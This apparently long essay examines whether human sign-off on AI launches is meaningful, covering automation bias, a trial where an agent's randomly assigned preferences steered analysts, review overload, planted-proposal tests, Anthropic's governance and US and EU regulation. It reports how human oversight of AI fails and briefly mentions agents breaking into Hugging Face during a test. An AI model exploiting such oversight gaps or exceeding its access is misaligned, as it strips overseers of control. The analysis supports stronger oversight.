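Suppose Ruth has to approve another launch. AI reviewers have written a 400-page safety report, compared three options and recommended deploying now. Ruth reads the two-page summary, sees nothing wrong and signs. If the reviewers had recommended waiting three months, she would have signed that too. The company can truthfully say a person made the decision, but Ruth's view of how bad a disaster would be had no effect on the outcome.

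The practical objection to reserving decisions for people is that most approvals will end up like Ruth's. If AI gathers the evidence, frames the options and recommends one, people may keep the right to decide but have little left to do except sign. They tend to rubber-stamp because they defer to machines, have too much to read, may not understand it, and see only the options the AI offers, and because refusing costs money.

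### Deference to machine advice

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to automated systems and examine the evidence less closely. Green reviews the research on it in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). People may fail to act because a system raised no alarm, or follow its advice despite evidence that it is wrong. For example, London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Training can reduce automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

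TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* describes five experiments that Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro released in July 2026. The 3,132 participants answered hard questions and could always say they didn't know. The AI suggestions they saw were deliberately wrong. Participants with a suggestion admitted ignorance far less often, and their accuracy fell to about a third of that of people without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Rewarding right answers and penalizing wrong ones helped only slightly.

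These experiments suggest that an executive's confidence in a decision is poor evidence that they checked it. They don't measure how much harm deference does in practice, because a good AI system is usually right and people who follow it will usually do better.

### The 86% trial

Deference is harder to detect when a question has more than one reasonable answer. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption about such questions, which is that an AI agent does the work and offers advice while the expert makes the decisions that matter. The trial behind it, which Apollo Research also cites, comes from Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin's *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*

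Fifty professional analysts worked with a Claude agent to evaluate a fictional programme and recommend whether to expand or end it. They made four choices about method, each between two defensible options. For each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent favoured, and the agent made the best honest case for it. The analysts didn't know about the coin. They chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time. If the agent had no influence, they would have matched it about half the time, so roughly 72 of every 100 choices seem to have depended on the coin.

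Yet more than half of the analysts considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent.

Both options were reasonable, so the analysts made no mistake in following the agent, and its arguments may have convinced them. But the opposite arguments would apparently have convinced most of them if the coin had landed the other way. A juror who hears only the prosecution may also vote sincerely to convict, but the trial is still unfair.

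The result may not fully apply to launches. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* notes that the researchers deliberately made the agents' preferences strong enough to measure and tested only one task and one model. The analysts spent about an hour on an invented problem, whereas an executive may have weeks, colleagues who disagree and a reputation to lose. Cornelißen (2026), in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, adds that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. That is a weakness, but choosing a convenient analysis is unlikely to explain an effect this large.

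### Too much to read and too hard to check

OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that one person reading full-time would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to finish the text those agents produced. Nobody had to read it all because a computer could verify the proof, but there is no similar way for a computer to verify that a safety report discusses the right dangers.

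At the largest companies, human reviewers already see less than 0.01% of what agents do, and an emergency could overwhelm them. If an incident set off 5,000 alarms, reviewers who kept handling about 50 cases a week would need nearly two years to finish. They could work faster in a crisis, but Pistillo and colleagues expect that the volume would still be so high that reviewers would have to either approve work they haven't examined or hand the review to more AI.

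Major decisions are much rarer. A company that launches six models a year could give its chief executive a week to consider each one. But the executive can read only a summary, and whoever writes it chooses what to leave out.

Reading everything doesn't help someone who can't understand it. Organisations adopt automated systems because they outperform people, then ask those people to catch the systems' mistakes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as one of the ironies of automation. The problem gets worse as people lose skills they no longer practise. Anthropic has reported that its teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

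Greater expertise doesn't reliably solve the problem either. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without software that marks possible cancers. The six most skilled readers missed more of the difficult cancers when they used the software. That is a small group, but other experts have shown a similar weakness. When researchers manipulated the asking prices of houses, the prices influenced estate agents' valuations as much as students' valuations. The students admitted this, while the agents mostly said they had relied on the property and their own judgment.

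### Control over the options

In 1997, the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Pistillo and colleagues cite this work for the general rule that people tend to approve the proposals of those who prepare their options. Omar was in this position when the AI proposed only one new safety threshold.

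Advice on earlier choices can also determine a later decision. In the 86% trial, the agents also had a randomly assigned preference about the final recommendation, but it made less difference. When the agent favoured expanding the programme, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it didn't. According to TecnoAndroid, this effect fell just short of statistical significance in the main analysis. Yet in an exploratory analysis, Herdagdelen and colleagues found that the agents' preferences on the four earlier choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the programme, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. An analyst could therefore resist the agent's advice on the final recommendation and still reach a conclusion determined by its earlier advice on method.

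The same could happen with a launch. Ruth might carefully consider the recommendation to deploy, even though the AI reviewers had already settled the matter by choosing which harms to test for.

Evidence can change how much people care about different outcomes. Green describes experiments in which judges, law students and members of the public made simulated decisions about bail and sentencing. Those who saw an algorithm's risk score gave risk more weight relative to other considerations, apparently without realising it. This seriously weakens the case for human decisions, because people are supposed to be the ones who weigh outcomes. If a safety report put the chance of disaster on its first page and the medical benefits in an appendix, Ruth might begin to weigh disasters more like Omar does, and the opposite layout might make Omar weigh them more like Ruth.

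### The cost of delay

As AI speeds up the rest of a project, the time people take to decide becomes a larger share of the total. Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which people spend 10 making decisions. If they decided twice as fast, the project would finish 5% sooner. Now suppose AI cuts the other 90 days to 10. People still need 10 days to decide, which is now half of the project, so deciding twice as fast would shorten it by 25%. Their judgment matters as much as before, but a manager who wants to save time has five times as much reason, in percentage terms, to hurry them.

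Competition adds to the pressure. AI companies expect that an early lead could become lasting once models help build their successors, so even a short delay may seem dangerous. Executives also get misleading feedback. Everyone can see within weeks what the company lost by refusing a launch, but approving one with a 0.1% chance of disaster will look right 999 times in 1,000. Someone who signs every proposal may therefore go years without seeing that this is a bad habit.

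None of this makes refusal impossible, as OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra shows.

### Rules that require a person

Governments often respond to worries about algorithms by requiring human involvement. Green surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents about government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, as the European Union's data protection law does. Another 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input.

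An organisation can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a person who signs them. Giving that person discretion gives them more power, but people often use it badly. For instance, American judges frequently overrule algorithms that recommend releasing a defendant before trial, so many more defendants stay in jail. The policies that require meaningful human input don't define it. They suggest that people should understand the algorithm, yet studies have found that explanations can make people trust its recommendations more, even wrong ones.

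Green concludes that people can't reliably do what these policies require, and that the policies give a false sense of security. Most of this evidence concerns accuracy, and some of it can be interpreted differently. A judge who detains more people than the algorithm recommends may care more about preventing crime, a value judgment that judges have some right to make. That wouldn't excuse treating Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score, which judges often did. Much of the research covers officials who handle many cases quickly, and senior executives with one launch to consider might do better.

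### Who gets the blame

A nominal human decision can also protect the people who really had control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the person who takes the blame a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system may similarly absorb the blame for a failure, protecting the technology and the organisation behind it, even if the operator had little control over what happened.

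Green describes a case of this kind in Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man because of an incorrect facial recognition match. The police chief and the companies that made the system blamed the officers for how they had investigated, and the chief said that facial recognition hadn't failed. The department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers should have investigated properly, but the chief and the companies were responsible for giving them such an unreliable system.

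When people only sign what the AI recommends, it complicates the idea that people should decide because they can answer for the decision. If a company gives a safety manager one afternoon and one recommended option, it can fire the manager after a disaster, but doing so mostly shields whoever set up the approval that way. A chief executive has a weaker excuse, because they could have allowed more time or asked for more options. Blame is fair only as far as the person had control, so a company can't make someone answerable just by having them sign.

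### Why an approval rate proves little

Counting how often people say yes may not be enough to detect rubber-stamping, but some of the official guidance in Green's survey uses this approach. Under that guidance, regulators should treat an algorithm's decisions as solely automated if people agree with it too often.

But approving 99% of proposals is exactly right if 99% of them are sound. Suppose AI agents make 1,000 proposals, of which 10 are flawed. Four managers review them:

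| Manager | Approval rate | Flawed proposals approved | Sound proposals rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds and rejects every flawed proposal | 99% | 0 | 0 |
| Rejects ten proposals at random | 99% | About 10 | About 10 |
| Signs everything | 100% | 10 | 0 |
| Finds every flaw, but rejects 5% to seem independent | 95% | 0 | 40 |

The best manager and the worst one have the same approval rate. A rule that people must disagree at least 5% of the time would make the best manager reject 40 sound proposals. The rule would also get harder to obey as the AI improved, because fewer proposals would be flawed.

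### Planting flawed proposals

Pistillo and colleagues propose a better test for decisions that a company reserves for people. The company would plant flawed proposals among those from its AI agents and measure the share of the planted ones that people reject. If it planted 50 in the example above, the best manager would reject all 50, while the one who rejects 1% of proposals at random would usually reject one or none. The company would also have to count how many sound proposals people rejected, since someone who rejected everything would get a perfect score on the planted ones.

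Other industries already use such tests. The US Transportation Security Administration projects fake images of weapons onto airport X-ray screens to measure how often screeners spot them. American clinical laboratories must analyse samples whose results the tester knows but the laboratory doesn't, alongside patients' samples, or they may face sanctions. People may be more careful when they suspect a test, so the results probably make them look better than they are.

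Anthropic acknowledged in August 2026 that it had not extensively evaluated the human review step behind its AI monitors, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work. Nobody appears to have published results from using planted proposals to test the people who approve an AI company's major decisions.

People who approve AI launches would be harder to test than airport screeners, who see so many bags that testers can plant a few hundred weapons without making the tests obvious. A company with six launches a year can't plant 50 fake proposals. If it planted five, a chief executive who catches only 80% of flaws would have about a one in three chance of catching all five. The company could get more data by testing executives on smaller decisions, such as new permissions for agents, or on realistic exercises between launches. It would have to reveal each planted proposal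 before anyone acted on it.

A planted error mainly tests accuracy, because it shows whether people notice mistakes. To test whether they apply their own values, the company could send them a proposal that has no factual errors but conflicts with a standard they have already set. Omar, for example, has concluded that he wouldn't accept more than about a 0.02% chance of disaster for an ordinary launch. The company could send him a proposal for an ordinary launch that carries a 0.1% chance, along with a persuasive summary and a recommendation to deploy. If he approved it and couldn't explain why he had changed his mind, he probably hadn't applied his own standard.

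Companies could also copy the design of the 86% trial. They would give two similar groups of executives the same evidence about an imaginary launch, but recommend launching to one group and not launching to the other. If nearly everyone followed the recommendation they received, the executives' own values would have had little effect on the result.

### What would make the decision a person's own

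Advice can influence a decision without determining it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a prison sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed it without seeing an algorithm's risk score. Green objects that there is no reason to use advice that never changes a decision. Evidence should change Ruth's mind if it shows that a disaster is more likely than she thought. It is hard to use such evidence without letting the recommendation replace her judgment, but several conditions could help.

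People could form their own view before seeing the AI's recommendation. Green cites experiments in which people made better use of an algorithm if they had to make a preliminary decision first. In the 86% trial, however, analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent argued for the other, according to Mediafax, compared with 6% when it agreed with them. Some of those who switched may have heard a good argument. Executives could start by stating their values before any evidence arrives. If Ruth wrote down that she considers a disaster 500 times as bad as an ordinary launch is good, anyone could later check whether her decision was consistent with that.

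The people deciding should also hear the case against the recommendation. The paper reporting the trial suggests that agents present the arguments for both options. This is a natural remedy for one-sided advice, but the trial didn't test it. It could fail if the same AI wrote both cases and made one weak, so a company might have a person or another developer's model argue against a launch.

A choice also requires real alternatives. If the only options are to launch today or cancel the model, most executives will launch. Adding the option of a three-month delay or a release to fewer customers lets them act on smaller doubts. Green considers tools that support a decision instead of recommending one promising, though researchers still need to evaluate them. Ruth's reviewers could, for example, show her how each option performs under different values and leave out the recommendation.

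Time matters most when the AI keeps working while people think. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued another two and a half hours. If the agent had paused automatically, the reviewer could have taken those hours to think without giving it more time to do harm. The equivalent for a launch is a rule that the model stays unreleased until somebody approves it. There seems to be no experiment showing how many days an executive needs to decide, and extra time won't help someone who spends it rereading the same summary.

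Written reasons give others something to question, as they do in administrative law. But the analysts in the trial gave reasons too, and most of them repeated the agent's. It would be better to require decision-makers to explain what they weighed differently from the AI, or what evidence would have led them to the opposite decision. The child welfare agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has required staff to justify in writing any decision to override its algorithm, and to get a supervisor's approval. Such a rule encourages people to agree with the algorithm if agreeing takes only a click. Requiring written reasons for agreeing as well would remove that bias.

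Finally, people need the power to refuse, because someone who can't refuse isn't deciding anything. Most officials in high-stakes settings already have this power, and Green's evidence suggests that it isn't enough by itself. It also has to be usable in practice. A safety officer who would lose a bonus by delaying a launch has less power to refuse than the company's rules grant.

### What Canada's rule can and cannot secure

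Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making sets rules for federal agencies. In the 2021 wording that Green quotes, decisions with a high or very high impact require "specific human intervention points during the decision-making process", and a human must make the final decision.

A rule like this can guarantee that a person has the authority to decide. Courts and auditors can check whether that person existed and whether the agency let software act alone. The intervention points also help by bringing people in before the end of the process. If a similar rule applied to AI companies, one such point could come before testing, when someone chooses which harms to look for.

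The rule can't guarantee that the person thinks. An official who has to make 300 final decisions in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each, and could accept every recommendation and still comply with the words quoted above.

A stricter law could set conditions that leave a record, such as a dated preliminary view, a list of the options considered and a minimum period before approval. People could fake some of these, for instance by having a chatbot write the preliminary view. Results from planted proposals would be harder to fake. Green wants government agencies to show evidence that their human oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and to get public approval for their reasons. A regulator could similarly refuse to count executives' approval as a safeguard until the company had shown that they reject bad proposals.

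### Does an uninformed choice confer any legitimacy?

An uninformed choice can still be valid. A legislator who votes for a bill without reading it helps make a binding law, and a chief executive who signs a contract without opening it commits the company to it. Their power comes from the voters or the board, and they don't lose it by using it carelessly. If Ruth's right to approve launches comes from her office, she exercises that right by signing, even if she read only the summary. Her signature also lets the public know who could have stopped the launch, so they can demand an explanation from her.

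But the decision was reserved for people because somebody has to weigh a possible disaster against the benefits, and Ruth didn't. She is like a patient who signs a consent form without finding out what the operation is, and so hasn't agreed to the risks even though the hospital has a signed form.

Whatever her values are, Ruth can't apply them unless she knows roughly how likely a disaster is, how uncertain that estimate is, who would suffer, what the launch would achieve and what else the company could do. She doesn't need to follow every calculation in the safety report, just as patients don't need to know how to perform an operation before agreeing to it.

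Ruth could also decide to follow the AI's recommendation because she has studied its record and believes that it weighs outcomes as she would. That would be a real choice to delegate, and the company should describe it as one. People outside the company could then ask what limits she had set and whether the decision was hers to delegate. They would have no reason to ask these questions if the company told them that she had made the decision herself.

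## Which people have the standing to decide?

Ruth has the right to approve launches because of the position her company gave her. The people a launch might kill had no part in appointing her. If an AI system may not expose them to a risk because they never gave it the authority, it is hard to see why Ruth may. This argument against letting AI systems make these decisions also seems to count against the executives who make them now.

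Being human isn't enough to give Ruth the right to approve the launch, since a passer-by is human too and has no such right. Defenders of human decisions assume that some people have that right, so they need to explain which people have it and where they got it.

### Running a company and endangering strangers

Shareholders can authorise a company's executives, through its board, to use what the company owns. Executives may therefore decide what to build, whom to hire and what to charge. But shareholders can't give executives the right to expose strangers to a risk of death, because they don't have that right themselves and don't gain it by pooling their savings. Customers can accept risks to themselves, but not on behalf of bystanders.

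A bakery doesn't need a public vote to send out a van that might hit a pedestrian, because the baker follows traffic laws that elected representatives made and insurance can compensate most victims. Executives could compare AI risks to this one, but a severe AI accident could harm more people than any insurer could pay for, and few laws limit how much risk of one a company may take. If a legislature has considered a risk and permitted it, an executive can cite that permission, which is much stronger support than the silence of a legislature that hasn't considered the risk yet.

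Executives need a mandate from outsiders to approve a launch, but they can generally refuse one on their own authority, because holding back a new model doesn't expose anyone to it. Patients may have to wait longer for a cure, but a company doesn't usually owe anyone a new product. One exception is withdrawing a security tool that hospitals rely on.

The objection also gives AI systems no standing to decide. If neither Ruth nor an AI has the public's authority, neither may approve a dangerous launch alone. The objection does change the claim, which is now that people with the right authority must decide.

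Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* that, since everyone bears the risks, "private companies must not be the only ones deciding what is 'safe enough.'" They point out that food and drug makers are not allowed to be the sole judges of their products' safety. They want outsiders to check whether a company has crossed risk thresholds and also to help set those thresholds, since setting them involves a value judgment.

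Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, said in October 2026 that companies should have to convince a federal regulator that a model is safe before they release it, as drug makers must convince the Food and Drug Administration (Entrepreneur, *He Helped Create Modern AI*). The case for outside approval is stronger for AI, because a drug mainly endangers patients who agree to take it, while a model can endanger people who have never used it. But a regulator would find a model harder to judge, because no trial can measure how often a model causes a catastrophe, whereas clinical trials can measure a drug's side effects.

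Some company leaders want governments more involved too. The Office of Rep. Whitesides describes a July 2026 statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies, including chief executives, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development. Asking for help with coordination doesn't amount to conceding that they lack a mandate.

### Who controls Anthropic?

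Anthropic has an unusual structure meant to protect its mission from investors, and its 2026 stock-market filing shows who its decision-makers answer to.

Anthropic's seven co-founders own Founder LLC, which holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Each founder has one vote on how to use that share, and the majority decides, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Four founders can therefore outvote all the public shareholders combined on these matters.

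The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds another special share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. The trust is supposed to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company and with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly, though it can replace most of the directors who could.

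The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members at the time of the filing were the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the trust's control of the board exempts Anthropic from a stock-exchange rule requiring an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, on that committee.

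If Anthropic's chief executive approved a launch that most of the people at risk would have refused, the board could dismiss him. The trust could replace most of the board, and the founders, including the chief executive, could replace the other directors. Nobody outside these groups could remove any of them. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said the trustees would elect their own successors.

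Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, so its directors must balance shareholders' returns against the interests of people affected by its conduct. But only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that duty, so someone endangered by a model can't enforce it unless they hold such a stake.

Protection from investors is still worth having. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* describes how OpenAI's board, which had no duty to increase profits, dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023. Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's staff objected. Altman returned five days later, and two of the directors who had dismissed him resigned. Anthropic's trust and founders would be harder to push aside.

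But the same structure also protects Anthropic's trustees from everyone else. Judges are hard to remove too, but they apply laws that a legislature made and explain their rulings in public. The trustees have no comparable public standard for how much risk is acceptable. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, the filing describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Even if they are, concluding from this that they may decide for everyone else would commit Estlund's expert/boss fallacy.

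### Comparing the candidates

Executives and trustees aren't the only people who could decide. The table compares them with three alternatives.

| Who decides | Whom they answer to | What they know | How fast they can act | How they can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company executives | The board | The model and its safeguards | Hours or days | They discount harm to outsiders when a launch is profitable |
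| Boards and trusts | Whoever appoints them, which may be themselves | Mostly what executives tell them | Days or weeks | They rely on executives for information or give in to investors and staff |
| Regulators | Elected officials and courts | Several companies' models, and who might misuse them | Weeks or months, but faster in an emergency | They grow too close to the industry or serve the government's own interests |
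| Legislatures | Voters | What voters care about, but little about any one model | Months or years | They reach no agreement, or pass laws that models soon outgrow |
| Citizens' panels | Nobody directly | Their own values, and what experts tell them | Weeks or months | They are swayed by whoever frames the question |

The groups with the best claim to speak for the public tend to be the slowest and to know the least about the models, so the work should be divided rather than left to one group. A legislature could limit how much risk the public should bear without knowing how a model did on a hacking test, and it wouldn't need to decide again for every launch. A regulator could apply that limit to each model, and executives could withdraw a model the same evening if it misbehaved. Nuclear and aviation regulators already divide the work with companies in roughly this way.

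### Does the United States license AI models?

As of early December 2026, no American statute requires federal approval before a company releases an AI model. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary framework that lets developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other partners. The order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes.

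Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. They returned on 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch.

The progressive Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing. Critics with other politics agree. In June, Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the order an involuntary approval system. The libertarian Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* warns that the government has kept ways to stop a release while claiming to have limited its power.

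An article in Just Security argues that the president couldn't have created a mandatory permit system without a statute authorising it, and that courts would quickly have stopped an attempt.

Companies have no licence to apply for, but a company that has seen a competitor lose its best products has good reason to wait for permission. Cato reports that Emil Michael, one of the leaders of the White House's AI task force, has said the government would probably use export controls again against a company that didn't "cooperate".

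The lack of published rules matters more for legitimacy than whether the arrangement counts as licensing. An elected president has a better claim than Ruth to decide for the American public, but voters can't judge how he uses this power if they don't know what he approved or why. The administration still hadn't published its framework in mid-October. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear even which models the framework covered. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, in which he warns that a president could secretly give his own party early access to a new model and deny it to the other party, though he doesn't claim this has happened.

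The White House has also asked companies to police themselves. On 29 September six of them signed a one-page accord, described in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). They agreed to have internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, though the task force has since set a 31 December deadline for hiring the auditors. An auditor can report that a company's controls work as intended, but the accord doesn't give auditors the job of judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

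### Three bills in Congress and one law in Europe

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main bills on advanced AI that Congress is considering. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the proposed bills and sets no binding federal safety standards. The original version, from July, would have let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before they release an advanced model. A model with inconclusive evidence about its safety would probably be released under FRONTIER but not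 under MONITOR.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with two Democratic sponsors and one Republican, goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before both internal and public deployment. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release. The regulator could also limit how fast capabilities grow and require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". The government could therefore decide how much autonomy AI systems have in AI research, which companies now decide.

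Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, although the power to issue emergency orders would start almost immediately. OpenAI's last two major releases were 11 weeks apart. At that rate, a company could launch about seven more models before most of the act applied.

Anthropic has drafted its own bill, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises. To block a model, the government would have to show a federal judge a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. These figures define how bad a disaster must be, but not how likely, so the judge would have to decide whether a 0.1% chance was enough.

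Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, as The Next Web reported that month. It can evaluate a model, restrict or block its access to the EU market, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies don't need the Commission's approval before launching a model, and they still write their own criteria for acceptable risk under the EU's Code of Practice, though the Commission can challenge those criteria.

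| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Power to block a model |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order of June | In force, with voluntary participation | None in the order itself, but the government has used export controls |
| White House accord | Signed, voluntary | None |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Proposed | The government could block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | No release of an advanced model without approval |
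| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | The commerce secretary could block a release or issue emergency orders |
| EU AI Act | Law | The Commission can restrict a model's access to the EU market |

### Why governments may decide badly

Legislatures are slow. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft law on AI, which they split up because as many as eight committees would have had to consider it. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven of the resulting bills cleared a House committee in July, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. Obernolte called it "a frustratingly slow process". A bill also needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto.

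Regulators can also be slow, so one bill, the American AI Security Act, would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a new model, or 60 with an extension. If the government missed the deadline, the company could deploy the model anyway. This would stop officials from blocking a model by doing nothing, but an understaffed agency could approve dangerous models by default.

Laws can also fail to cover the cases they are meant to address. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, and fine companies up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers systems offered to other parties and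 incidents outside structured testing. The breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to it.

Regulators may come to share the industry's outlook because they depend on companies for expertise and information. Governments also have their own interests, so one that wants a model for its military may accept risks that its citizens would refuse. Cato worries that officials could use safety powers to punish a company whose models they consider "too woke".

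The Center for American Progress wants any decision to restrict a model to be subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. These checks would make abuse harder but could slow urgent decisions. If governments still decided badly, someone who cares only about outcomes might prefer to leave launches to companies, but a regulator's failures wouldn't give Ruth the authority she lacks.

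National borders are a harder problem. American voters can remove a president who approves a reckless launch, but a nurse in Nairobi can't, even if the model helps someone attack her hospital. The EU can keep a model off its own market but can't stop people elsewhere from using it against Europeans. At the 2024 summit in Seoul, 27 countries and the EU said they intended to define thresholds for severe AI risks, as Raman and colleagues recount. Governments acting together through a treaty could represent more of the people at risk than one government can. Until such a treaty exists, even the most democratic government can authorise a launch on behalf of only some of the people it endangers, though that is still more of them than a company can represent.

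### What level of risk would the public accept?

Americans want more control over AI. *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* (Wiblin) cites polls in which four in five wanted the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slowed development, and 67% thought AI was advancing too quickly. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an Annenberg survey in which 65% of respondents, and 53% of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll that month said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates.

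These pollsters didn't ask how large a chance of disaster people would accept, or in return for what. Ruth and Omar could both tell a pollster that AI is advancing too quickly and still disagree about a launch with a 0.1% risk of disaster. The polls therefore give legislators a reason to act, but legislators can't learn from them where to set the limit.

Raman and colleagues recommend setting thresholds through deliberation among many groups, and they consulted widely on their own proposals. Their first draft covered only capabilities that people could deliberately misuse. After two workshops and changes in European policy, they added harms such as discrimination and economic disruption. Consultation can therefore affect which harms count. But the participants came from universities, companies, governments and civil society groups, so they weren't a cross-section of the people at risk.

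A citizens' panel would come closer, because its members are chosen largely at random and hear evidence before they answer. In 2017 Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, which had 99 such members, recommended changing the country's constitutional ban on abortion. The recommendation was not binding. Parliament then put the decision to a referendum, and voters approved the change in 2018.

Members of a panel on AI could say how large a chance of disaster they would accept from an imaginary launch in return for a stated benefit. The organisers would have to ask in several ways, because people find small probabilities hard to judge. If members accepted a risk of 1 in 1,000 under one wording and refused 1 in 10,000 under another, their answers would reflect the wording more than their values.

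The panel might not agree on a number. If half its members chose limits near Ruth's 0.2% and half near Omar's 0.02%, the legislature would still have to set the limit. But it would have learned that hardly anyone accepted 1%, which would be enough to rule out some launches.

The public's limited knowledge of AI is a fair objection to setting limits by quick poll, but a weaker one to using a panel that has spent weeks hearing evidence, particularly as its members wouldn't have to estimate the risk themselves. They would have to decide how many deaths a faster cure is worth risking, and AI researchers have no special expertise in that.

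### A named person who answers for the system

Whoever sets the limit, somebody inside the company has to keep to it. *When AI Runs Itself* (2026), by the law firm Katten, proposes borrowing a rule from finance. American brokers must name the people who supervise their staff and automated systems, and generally can't escape liability by blaming the software. A company that deploys a highly autonomous AI system could name a senior person who answers for what the system does. That person would need the authority to pause the system and enough understanding of it to know when. A model that can change its own code would need far more supervision than one that drafts emails.

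Katten doesn't specify penalties for the named person, but there are examples in finance. British regulators can fine or ban a senior manager who didn't take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many lost access to their accounts. The Prudential Regulation Authority later fined the bank's former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to supervise the work properly. In the United States, a chief executive who wilfully certifies a false financial report can go to prison for up to 20 years.

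Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed something similar for AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes her framework, which she hasn't yet introduced as a bill. Executives would certify their companies' safety every quarter under penalty of perjury, and boards would include a union representative and a public-interest advocate. The threat of perjury would discourage lying but not recklessness, because an executive could truthfully report a 1% chance of disaster and launch anyway without committing perjury.

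A penalty that applies only after a disaster may also have little effect. Suppose an executive who cares only about money would earn a $1 million bonus from a launch with a 0.1% chance of disaster. A fine after a disaster would have to exceed $1 billion to outweigh the bonus, and no executive could be sure of paying that. If inspectors instead examined one launch in five and always detected a reckless approval, a fine of just over $5 million for the approval would be enough, whether or not a disaster followed. Bans and prison sentences could work in the same way if the law punished the decision and not just its result.

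The British test of reasonable steps would help protect a named person who had little real control over a launch. A manager who asked for more time and reported the problem would have a defence.

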